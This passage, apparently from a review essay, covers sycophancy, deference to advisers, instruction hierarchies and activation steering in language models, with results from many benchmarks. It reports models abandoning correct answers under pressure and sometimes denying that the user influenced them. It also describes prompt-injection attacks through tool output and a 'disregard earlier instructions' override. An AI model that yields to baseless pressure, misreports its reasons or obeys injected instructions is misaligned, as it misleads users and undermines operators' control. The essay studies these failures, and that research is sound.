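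The claim about document quality is the weakest, because the experiments never varied that quality. It rests on the contrast between the passages used by Longpre and colleagues and those used by Xie and colleagues. The experiments do show that most models, when given only one document, followed it about equally often whether the subject was obscure or famous. Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that a different rule applies.

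A single rule could produce both patterns. Suppose a document adds 8 to the log-odds of its answer when the model sees it alone, but only 4 when the model has already answered. If the log-odds of the document's answer start at −2 for an obscure fact and −4 for a famous one, a lone document raises the probabilities to 99.8% and 98.2%, which are nearly the same. If the model has already answered, they reach 88% and 50%. Llama 4 Maverick fits this explanation. It followed lone documents less often than any other model did, and its rate of following them fell from 95% for obscure subjects to 72% for famous ones. A few absurd statements, such as an ancient Assyrian king being the father of a US senator, contributed to its resistance.

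## Does a user's insistence count as evidence?

A user who disagrees with a model is a source like any other, so the formula for reports applies to what they say. Suppose the museum closes at either five or six, the model gives six a probability of 80%, and the user says "I think it's five." If users who say this are right 60% of the time, the probability of six should fall to 73%.

Repeating the claim three more times adds almost no evidence, because every repetition comes from the same memory. An observer who mistakenly counted all four statements as independent would lower the probability of six to 44%. Insistence may show that the user is surer than they first sounded, which could justify a slightly higher estimate of their reliability. A new reason can matter far more. If the user is standing in front of the museum's sign, and such reports are right 95% of the time, the probability of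 six should drop to 17%.

*Sycophancy* is moving further towards a user's view than the user's evidence justifies. If a model's confidence dropped from 80% to 50% after the first "I think it's five", it would have moved by 1.39 in log-odds. The evidence justified a move of 0.41, so the excess would be 0.98.

Most benchmarks count changed answers. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), in the SycEval benchmark a change from right to wrong under pushback is "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right is "progressive sycophancy". But whether the final answer is correct doesn't show whether the change was justified, since a good reason can point to a wrong answer and baseless insistence can happen to be correct. *BeliefScope* (2026) adds that these benchmarks seldom vary evidence and pressure independently.

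Even a bare "Are you sure?" is hard to judge. Suppose users ask it after 30% of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The question then multiplies the odds of an error by six, so a model's confidence in its answer should drop from 80% to 40%. In a typical test, the simulated user questions every answer, so the question carries no information, but the model has no way to detect this. In an early experiment by Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers after being asked the question.

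### Opposing advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the excess directly by giving models advice with a stated accuracy. The advice was attributed to an invented language model, so the experiment tests how models respond to disagreement in general, not how much they defer to users.

The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its confidence in its answer. They then repeated the question, adding that another model, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a control condition, they hid the other model's answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the first answer this way is impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

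When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the adviser disagreed. On a question with two options, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched even when its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
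|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma changed many answers it had given with fairly high confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is only guessing. The thresholds imply a log-odds shift of 1.2 in this case, where no shift was justified, and a shift of 3.2 where 0.85 was justified.

Across all accuracies, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it only 1.10 times as much. Noise between the two prompts can't explain the difference, because confidence stayed the same on average when the prompt hid both answers.

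Showing Gemma its own answer had the opposite effect. Without any advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. The answer came from knowledge that the model still had, so seeing it again should have added no evidence. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, showing that answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change its mind.

These faults partly offset each other in an ordinary conversation, where the model's earlier answer is visible. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden but 9 points too high when it was visible. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also held on to visible answers and overreacted to opposing advice.

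### The user and a third party

When a model moves towards a user's opinion, it may be responding partly to the opinion itself and partly to the fact that the user holds it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate these effects in *BASIL* by attributing the same belief to a named third party. They asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a conversation ending in a certain way or people in a given country finding an action acceptable. Each prompt contained relevant evidence and either no opinion, a third party's belief that the outcome would occur, or the same belief stated by the user.

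| Model | Shift in log-odds for a third party's belief | Further shift when the user holds the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two small Llama models shifted almost entirely because the opinion was the user's, while most of GPT-4o-mini's shift would have occurred whoever held the opinion. The sizes of these effects are uncertain. When the researchers sampled five estimates for each question instead of one, the further shift that Llama-3.2-1B made when the opinion was the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.35. This further shift is excessive only if the user is no better informed than the third party. That is a fair assumption here because the prompts gave neither any credentials.

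Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion made the models' estimates less consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome did or didn't occur, then calculated the probability that these answers imply.

This test shows how sycophancy can improve an estimate by accident. Suppose the probability of an outcome, calculated from a model's own figures, is 67%. A model that responds too weakly to the evidence and says 57% may rise to 64% when the user says they expect the outcome, which reduces its error from 10 points to 3. A model that responds too strongly and says 75% may rise to 80%, which increases its error from 8 points to 13. In both cases, the user's opinion moves the estimate by the same amount in log-odds, though it is not a good reason to change it.

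GPT-4o-mini's error fell by 0.104 in cases like the first and rose by 0.097 in cases like the second, so its average error hardly changed.

This second measure has a weakness. The calculated probability takes the evidence into account but gives the user's opinion no weight, although Atwell and colleagues argue that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence.

### Authority, consensus, persistence and citations

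Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether seven models change their answers more readily when the user is right. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong, using the same wording in both cases.

If H is the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong, two measures from signal detection theory are

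d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Discrimination, d′, is higher when the model distinguishes better between the two kinds of user. The bias, c, is negative when the model gives way easily to everyone. A model that gives way to 90% of users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. If the rates are 50% and 15%, d′ is almost the same, at 1.04, but c is 0.52. The second model has a much better flip rate but is no better at recognizing a valid correction.

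| Model | Gave way when the user was wrong | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too near the ceiling to estimate |

The pressure itself mattered, since Llama changed only 4% of its right answers when the user merely asked it to double-check.

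Persistence and stronger wording had little effect beyond that of the first challenge. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness, the model was most likely to give way on the first turn. This is partly a selection effect, because conversations continue only if the model has already resisted. But stronger wording also had little effect in single-turn conversations. It made Ministral 14B give way more often and both GPT-6 models less often, with no clear effect on the others.

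Citations, which named a textbook without describing what it said, were more effective. Compared with plain disagreement, they made five models more inclined to give way and four worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a reader who recognized the real titles would have found it easier to tell whether the user was right.

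Only the second experiment by Basta and colleagues included appeals to consensus and evidence that a model could check. In it, a customer-support agent was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message reported that the user had passed verification. Five models never made the change without that report, whatever the user said, and acted on at least 98% of verified requests. When unverified users claimed authority, Ministral 3B broke the rule in 36% of conversations, compared with at most 5% for any other kind of pressure, including consensus. Persistence never caused a violation in any model. GPT-6 Luna, which sometimes abandoned correct answers in the first experiment, never broke the rule, perhaps because the policy stated exactly which evidence to accept.

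Under the researchers' standard, a model should give no weight to a claim of expertise or consensus that it can't verify. This makes sense for account security, where impostors have good reason to claim authority, but it is too strict for a question about museum hours, where few people would lie.

After the conversations in the first experiment, the researchers asked each model whether the user's message had changed its answer. When a model had abandoned a right answer without being given a citation, five models denied the user's influence 1% to 9% of the time, Ministral 14B 16% of the time and Ministral 8B 31%. These figures are less reliable than the others because human coders often disagreed about the explanations and some models misunderstood which message the question referred to.

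### Approval or ordinary updating?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that training rewards it, because people, and the models trained to predict their ratings, tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this explanation overemphasizes the user. It proposes that models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the prompt, and that factual sycophancy occurs when this useful process gives a user's claim too much weight.

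Two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) answered questions accompanied by claims that supported a wrong option. Claims from experts, reference works and tools changed more answers than the user's belief did, and a source's influence grew with its stated accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

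Another test used two kinds of prompt, one in which the user would see the reply and one in which only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, since they correctly answered questions about who would see the reply and used that information in a points game where the best choice depended on it.

This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please whoever was watching, but weaker evidence about why they defer. Both prompts said that only factual correctness affected the score, which may have removed any reason to seek approval. A habit learned from users' rewards could also persist when no user is present. Rewards for following hints, the explanation Guo and colleagues give, would produce much the same pattern, since such training could increase the influence of every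 source. The models may therefore have learned to defer through training for approval, even if they now update their answers in response to any source.

Still, Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with *BASIL*. But users don't always have more influence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models notes that contained the information needed to correct a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 61% of its errors when the prompt called the text a reference note, but 54% when the user presented the same text as their own view. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 54% and 40%.

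The dispute matters because reducing deference to users may also make models ignore good evidence, if that deference is part of how they update in general. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it distinguished less between the user and the credible source, with a gap of 6 percentage points against Sonnet's 20. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both rates. In two small open models, removing 1,000 weights chosen for their role in sycophancy made the models update less on credible sources too.

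### What remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to take the user's word as proof. Basta and colleagues told three models to recheck an answer when a user disputed it, and to change it only if the check or a verifiable fact supported the change. When the user claimed authority, the instruction cut how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also cut how often it accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to all users, but became no better at distinguishing valid corrections from wrong ones.

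*FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, using 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy and 110 in which some validation was appropriate. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. An instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight more often withheld warranted validation.

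Training can have a similar drawback. Ma, Zou and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. In one version, the better response stuck to a correct answer under pressure. After this training, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned on a fact-checking dataset fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points.

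The trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training reduced yielding by 42 points and also increased corrections by about 10 points. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on both goals together, it improved at both on three of the four datasets. Qwen3-8B, which already rarely yielded, improved at both on only one. The researchers also counted some minor trade-offs, such as a case where one measure of updating fell by 3 points and the other rose slightly.

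*BASIL* tested another kind of training, in which Llama-3.2-1B learned from its own most Bayesian estimates. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but a third party's influence rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The gap between the two narrowed largely because the model had begun to follow third parties. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two estimates, reduced the user's extra influence to 0.41 and raised the third party's influence to only 0.29.

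Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, designed a reward that treats pressure and evidence separately. For each question, they wrote two passages that supported opposite answers. They recorded the model's reply to each passage without pressure, then added a user who claimed authority and always asserted the same answer. The reward has five parts:

- resisting pressure, by not contradicting the unpressured reply to the same passage
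- following the passage
- adopting the opposite position when the passage supports it
- avoiding vague agreement
- giving the correct answer, on factual questions

A model that stuck to one answer would score badly, because the two passages require different answers. Removing the first part raised the model's score for yielding to pressure from 0.03 to 0.15 but barely changed its score for following the passage. Removing the second part nearly halved the score for following the passage and affected yielding much less. This suggests that training can control the two behaviours separately.

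On a separate test in which the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the full reward reduced sycophancy by 16 to 17 percentage points in five small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, which is still high. On the researchers' own test, the models already kept their position about 95% of the time, so there was little room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B also never yielded to their version of "Are you sure?", even before training, whereas *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that it changed 38.6% of its answers after pushback that contained no argument or evidence. Results on one test may therefore be a poor predictor of results on another.

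The reward may also teach the model to trust documents too much, instead of trusting users too much. The two passages support opposite answers, so on any factual question at least one of them is misleading, but the model is rewarded for following both.

A remedy can also work outside the model. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on choosing safe websites, finding genuine bargains and selecting code that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 advised them, trying either to help or to mislead. When asked to rate the advice on a scale from −1 to 1, the models gave good advice an average of 0.54 and bad advice −0.47, but they often followed the bad advice anyway.

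The researchers' "vigilance harness" is software that asks the model for its own choice without showing it the advice. In a separate prompt, the model rates the adviser's recommended action, and the software uses this rating to update a trust score for the adviser. The software chooses the adviser's recommendation over the model's choice only if the trust score exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. The paper's averages imply a success rate of about 71% without any advice.

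| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| A warning that advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

These figures show that most of the benefit of good advice is lost, although the paper describes the harness as largely keeping it. The loss follows from the formula, in which a favourable rating v raises trust from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.5 + v²/4. A typical rating of 0.54 gives 0.57, which is too low to override a model that succeeds 70% of the time alone. Even a perfect rating gives only 0.75, so in a task with a single decision, a model that succeeds more than 75% of the time alone would never defer to the adviser.

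By these averages, the harness's caution works better than no protection if more than about a third of advisers are malicious. If fewer are, the help lost outweighs the harm prevented.

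## Do system prompts prevail because of their authority?

An instruction, unlike a closing time, can't be correct or incorrect. If the system prompt says "answer in JSON" (a strict format that other software can read) and the user says "answer in plain prose", the model can follow only one of them, and it can't use the sources' past accuracy to decide which.

### Why instructions don't add up

When one source names Paris and another names Lima, an ideal observer can give the more probable answer. Choosing by probability doesn't help when instructions conflict. If the developer asked for JSON and the user asked for prose, a model that returned JSON 65% of the time would crash the developer's program on the other 35% of its replies, and the user would usually not get prose.

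Evidence also accumulates in a way that instructions shouldn't. Enough weak witnesses can outweigh a strong one if they are independent, but a user who asks for prose ten times doesn't gain the developer's right to set the format. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, express this with weights. Each instruction has an authority level A, which is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user, and 2 for tools, documents and earlier conversation. Its weight is

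B^(K − A)

where K is the number of levels and B is a large number. If B were 10, ten user instructions would tie with one system instruction, so B has to exceed the number of instructions in the prompt. A fixed priority is therefore an extreme case of weighting, in which no number of lower-level instructions can outweigh a higher one.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the same idea as a procedure. Start with every possible reply, and keep those that the highest-priority role allows. Then go down the roles in order and narrow the set each time, but skip any role whose instructions would leave no reply at all. If 𝓑 is the set of remaining replies and 𝓒 is the set that the next role allows, the rule is

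𝓑 becomes 𝓑 ∩ 𝓒 if the two sets overlap, and stays the same if they don't.

Suppose the system prompt requires JSON and the user asks for plain prose in Spanish. No reply can be both JSON and plain prose, so the rule, read literally, excludes the user's whole message, including the harmless request for Spanish. Yang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the prompt into single instructions. One program identifies contradictory pairs, and another finds the compatible set with the greatest total weight. In this example, that set leaves out only the request for prose, so the user gets Spanish text inside JSON.

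### Priority or evidence of what people want

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user, tool. In its example, a developer tells a model acting as a maths tutor not to give away answers, but a student begs for the solution to an equation. The model should factor the equation and ask the student to finish solving it.

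Besides ranking roles, OpenAI assigns an authority level to each of its own rules. A user can't override the rules against helping to build a bomb, but OpenAI says a request for a "roast" should generally override its default policy against abuse. These details date from March 2026, before the October reorganisation, which Mowshowitz judged similar in practice. Anthropic says Claude has three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, the operators who build applications, and the users. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mostly on explanation and guidance, and includes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values.

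One way to understand such rules is as a fixed priority. Another is to treat each instruction as evidence of what the people entitled to direct the model want. The ideal observer then applies again, but it estimates those people's wishes.

The two views often predict the same reply. Suppose the museum's system prompt says "Answer in one sentence", and a user asks for ten paragraphs on the history of the building. A model that gives the system prompt fixed priority would reply with one sentence. So would a model that treats the instruction as evidence, because the museum evidently wants short replies even when users ask for long ones.

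The wording of a one-sentence limit can conflict with what its writer wanted. For example, a visitor in a wheelchair might ask how to reach the third floor, when the route involves a ramp, two lifts and a door that staff have to unlock. The literal rule still allows only one sentence, but whoever wrote it was probably thinking of questions about opening hours and would prefer directions that the visitor can follow. OpenAI's policy leaves some room for this reading, because it tells models to prioritise the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions, and a model has to infer the spirit.

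Inference of this kind is open to abuse because people, unlike thermometers, can change what they report once they learn how much weight it gets. Suppose the museum forbids the assistant to give out staff phone numbers, but has lifted the rule for 1% of users. Those users always mention their exemption, and 5% of the others falsely claim to have one. The claim has a Bayes factor of 20, which raises the probability from 1% to 17% that the user is entitled to a number. Once people learn that the claim works, everyone makes it, and the probability falls back to 1%.

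An observer that foresaw this would give such claims almost no weight where a mistake could do serious harm, which is close to a fixed priority. It could apply the one-sentence rule less strictly, because an unnecessary second sentence does little harm.

### Information without authority

The right to instruct and the ability to inform can belong to different sources, as the museum's closing time shows.

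| Source | As evidence of the closing time | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt from last year that lists six o'clock | Weak if the hours have changed | Sets the rules for the conversation |
| User who guesses seven | Weak | Directs the answer within those rules |
| The museum's own web page, which lists five | Strong | No authority |
| Live schedule that the system prompt tells the model to obey | Strong | The authority that the developer delegated |

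A model should trust a museum's web page about the opening hours, but shouldn't obey an instruction on the same page to recommend the gift shop. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes content that a tool supplies for a task from authority that someone has delegated to the tool. If a system prompt requires the model to follow the output of a program that checks permissions, the model obeys the tool because the developer said so. A retrieved document that merely claims to contain an official decision has no such authority.

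The distinction also limits the authority of system prompts and users. A user may choose the language of the reply, but this doesn't make the user's assumptions true. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises among the August 2026 changes to the Model Spec.

### What the system role adds

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (*How Language Models Choose Sides*, 2026) ran a same-channel control, which put both instructions in the user message, to separate the effect of the system prompt's authority from the effect of its position at the start.

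The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as JSON or plain English, English or Spanish, and all capitals or normal capitalisation. A program could check which instruction a reply had followed. Eight open models carried out 50 tasks with each pair, and the two instructions were swapped so that each appeared in the system prompt. The researchers also worded the system prompt and the user's instruction in five ways each, from plain to insistent.

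When given only one instruction, every model obeyed it more than 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

The *System Authority Delta* (SAD) is the share of replies that follow the system prompt minus the share that follow the same instruction in a control, where it comes first in the user message and the conflicting instruction comes second. Suppose a model follows the system prompt in 60% of conflicts. If it follows the first instruction in 35% of control trials, its SAD is +0.25, and the system role has increased the instruction's influence. If the control rate is also 60%, the SAD is 0, and the role has had no effect. If the control rate is 80%, the SAD is −0.20, and the model would have followed the instruction more often in the user message.

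| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Putting an instruction in the system role increases its influence in three of the eight models and reduces it in three others. The result for Gemma-3-27B is a check on the measure. Its chat template has no system role and pastes the system prompt into the user's message, so the two conditions are almost the same prompt and the SAD should be close to zero.

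The way each developer trained its models seems a more likely cause of the differences than size, which doesn't explain them on its own. The effect grows with size among the Gemma 4 models, but the two Llama models have nearly the same negative score even though one is about nine times as large.

The control isn't perfectly neutral. When one person writes "answer in JSON" and then "answer in prose", a reader may take the second instruction as a change of mind. This would lower the control rate and raise the SAD. The scale also has a ceiling, since a model that nearly always follows the first instruction in the control has little room to improve. (The SAD uses only plainly worded prompts, so it can't be calculated from the range of 10% to 96%, which covers all 25 combinations of wording.)

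Wording mattered too. When the system prompt stated that it had absolute priority, gpt-oss-20b followed it 27 percentage points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. When the user told the model to disregard earlier instructions, both Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while the three models with a clearly positive SAD showed no such drop. If models gave system prompts a fixed priority, neither kind of emphasis should matter. On the evidence view, an emphatic system prompt is some evidence of how much the developer cares.

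A model can recognise a conflict without using the system role to resolve it. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its replies, far more than any other model, but the system role had almost no effect on its choices.

### Reading and changing the outcome

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also looked for the outcome inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to predict which instruction would win. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 97% accurate at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. (The figure gives equal weight to both outcomes.)

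Some instructions prevail nearly every time, so a fair test compares the probe with a classifier given only which conflict the prompt contains, how it is worded, and which side has which instruction. That classifier was 80% accurate, and the probe was 17 points more accurate. The probe's advantage was 20 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 16 on gpt-oss-20b.

A model that sometimes follows each side must differ internally between the two cases, so the accuracy isn't surprising in itself, and it doesn't imply a general signal for authority. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 68% and 65% within that category but only 50% and 56% on the others, where guessing would give 50%.

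To test whether such a signal can affect the outcome, the researchers changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote replies. This part of the study covers one model and four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They trained a probe on each conflict, averaged the four directions the probes found, and added the average to the activations at layer 12. Among replies that weren't garbled, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%.

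The average of the four directions worked better than any one alone. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 16%, so a direction can predict the model's choice well and still be ineffective at changing it.

The gain was uneven in a way that matters for its interpretation. When the system prompt asked for plain text and the user for JSON, steering raised compliance with the system prompt to 85%. When the two swapped instructions, compliance stayed near zero. A push towards plain text, whoever had asked for it, would produce the same pattern. (The paper's opening illustration shows a steered model returning JSON as the system prompt asked, which is the arrangement where steering failed.)

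The conflict over verb tense was equally lopsided. Its checker also counted any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, so one steered reply in the future tense passed. The other two conflicts are better evidence that steering affects priority, because steering favoured the system prompt whichever instruction the prompt contained.

### Conflicts with users and with tools

Earlier benchmarks cover more realistic conflicts but usually lack a same-channel control. According to McCauley and colleagues, *Control Illusion*, by Geng and colleagues, tests whether models favour certain kinds of constraint even when this violates the assigned priority of system over user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite it as evidence that models often comply poorly with system instructions. *IHEval* also includes conversation history and tool outputs, though it supplies the tool calls ready-made. *Seeing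 Through Conflicts* (2026) mentions a later benchmark with up to 12 levels of priority, and itself extends the problem to instructions in images.

IH-Benchmark has 2,323 conflict scenarios. In some, a user challenges a rule in the system prompt. In others, the user sets an ordinary task and a tool's output contains a conflicting instruction. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations five times each. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the higher-priority source prevailed.

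| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the scores don't cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. The best models had nearly solved both halves of the test, but Grok 4.20 shows that a model can follow its system prompt and still follow instructions in a web page. Models that passed had usually done the user's task rather than refused to do anything. In a sample of 10,000 passes in the tool scenarios, a judge rated the user's task as fully completed in 79% and substantially completed in another 17%.

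In the tool scenarios, models were least likely to resist instructions about format, such as adding an emoji or replying in another language. They resisted these 50% of the time on average, compared with 78% for unauthorised actions and 80% for unauthorised disclosure.

Part of the weakness may come from a disagreement about the rule. If the user has said nothing about emojis, a reply can follow both the user's instructions and the web page's, so a model using the narrowing procedure in *IH-Challenge* would follow the page's request. IH-Benchmark counts the same reply as a failure, because the page had no authority to add a requirement. The disagreement goes back to the early research on hierarchies. According to Willison's *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI's researchers argued in 2024 that refusing every instruction in untrusted text could make a model less useful, and that a model should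 consider whether the instruction fits the goals of those with more authority.

The ambiguity can't explain all the failures, since models also failed where the user's wishes were obvious. When a tool's output contained an instruction to misreport what the tool had found, they resisted only 45% of the time.

Stating the rule helped some models greatly. When the system prompt had no warning about tools, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the tools' instructions. A detailed warning raised Grok's rate to 89% but Nova's only to 35%. Grok evidently could tell the tool's text from the user's, but didn't treat it as lacking authority until the system prompt said so.

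Models also followed system prompt rules more often when the rules were reinforced with clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override them. In matched scenarios where the user openly asked the model to break a rule, average compliance was 78% for plain rules and 93% for reinforced ones. The system role alone therefore did not determine the outcome.

### Training for a hierarchy

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, argued that models often gave system prompts the same priority as text from strangers. It proposed training models on conflicts between priority levels. According to The Decoder, that version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, had three levels, and relied on other language models to judge the replies. Wu and colleagues later tried marking priority in the input itself by adding a different numerical signal to the tokens from each level.

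Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI describe three ways this kind of training can go wrong. A model may fail a hard task for reasons unrelated to priority, a judge may reward the wrong reply, and the model may learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

The training tasks are therefore simple. A high-priority message might be "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", and a short program checks whether the reply obeys. Another model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the trained model break the rule. It tests each attempt on the current version of the trained model and revises the message based on the result, so the attempts become harder to resist as the trained model improves. Some tasks penalize unnecessary refusals. In one, the system prompt gives a password and states that it is not confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

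GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests of hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after this training. Its success rate against people trying to defeat it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

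Newer OpenAI models also follow the company's rules more closely in general. On a broad test of compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI reports scores of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also reports improvement in respecting the chain of command.

### Roles or shortcuts?

A higher score doesn't show that a model has learned what roles mean. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to follow a hierarchy often teaches them superficial shortcuts instead of a real separation of roles.

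The OpenAI study provides some evidence that the trained model didn't just learn the simplest shortcuts. The model improved on tasks where refusing was wrong, so it hadn't just learned to refuse. It also became better at resisting lower-priority messages made to look like system messages, a kind of attack left out of its training. That requires relying more on the real role marks than on text that imitates them. In IH-Benchmark, such imitation still worked on many models. Formatting that made an instruction appear to come from outside the tool's output lowered average resistance from 75% to 70%.

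The order of the messages is harder to rule out as an explanation. System messages normally come first, so a model that had learned to obey the earlier instruction would pass most of these tests. After training, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user and from 83% to 95% on those between developer and user, but stayed at 86% on those between system and developer. This is consistent with the model having learned some narrow rule, because a model that had learned to compare any two roles should have improved on all three, unless the training included too few conflicts between system and developer.

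Researchers could settle much of this by running the same-channel control on a model before and after training. Suppose the model's compliance with the system prompt rises from 60% to 90%. If the share of replies that follow the first of two instructions in a single user message also rises from 60% to 90%, the model has learned to prefer whatever comes first. If that share stays at 60%, the SAD rises from zero to +0.30, and the improvement depends on the role. Researchers could also test this by placing the system message after the user's, so that order and authority favour different instructions.

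## Does one internal mechanism weigh all sources?

A model's answer can reflect every source in the prompt even if no part of the model compares them. Each layer of a transformer takes the activations (the numbers computed so far for each token) and adds something to them. Apart from a rescaling step, the final log-odds between two answers are a weighted sum of everything the layers have added. Suppose one component copies "five" from the museum's web page and another retrieves "six" from training. Their effects add up in the log-odds even if neither component responds to the other. The formula that predicted how vision-language models combine text and images could therefore hold with or without a common stage that compares the sources.

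If one mechanism weighed all sources, then the web page, the user and the model's memory would all feed into one signal, and changing that signal would change the influence of each. Researchers can look for such a signal in models whose weights are public.

### Reading, steering and patching

*Reading* means predicting something from the activations. For example, a probe might be trained to detect whether a prompt contains an expert's claim. The related logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into answer probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

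*Steering* changes the activations. Researchers often average the activations over prompts with a note and over prompts without one, and call the difference a direction, v. They can add a multiple of v to an activation h, or remove whatever part of h lies along v (after scaling v to length 1):

h + αv (adding)

h − (h · v)v (removing)

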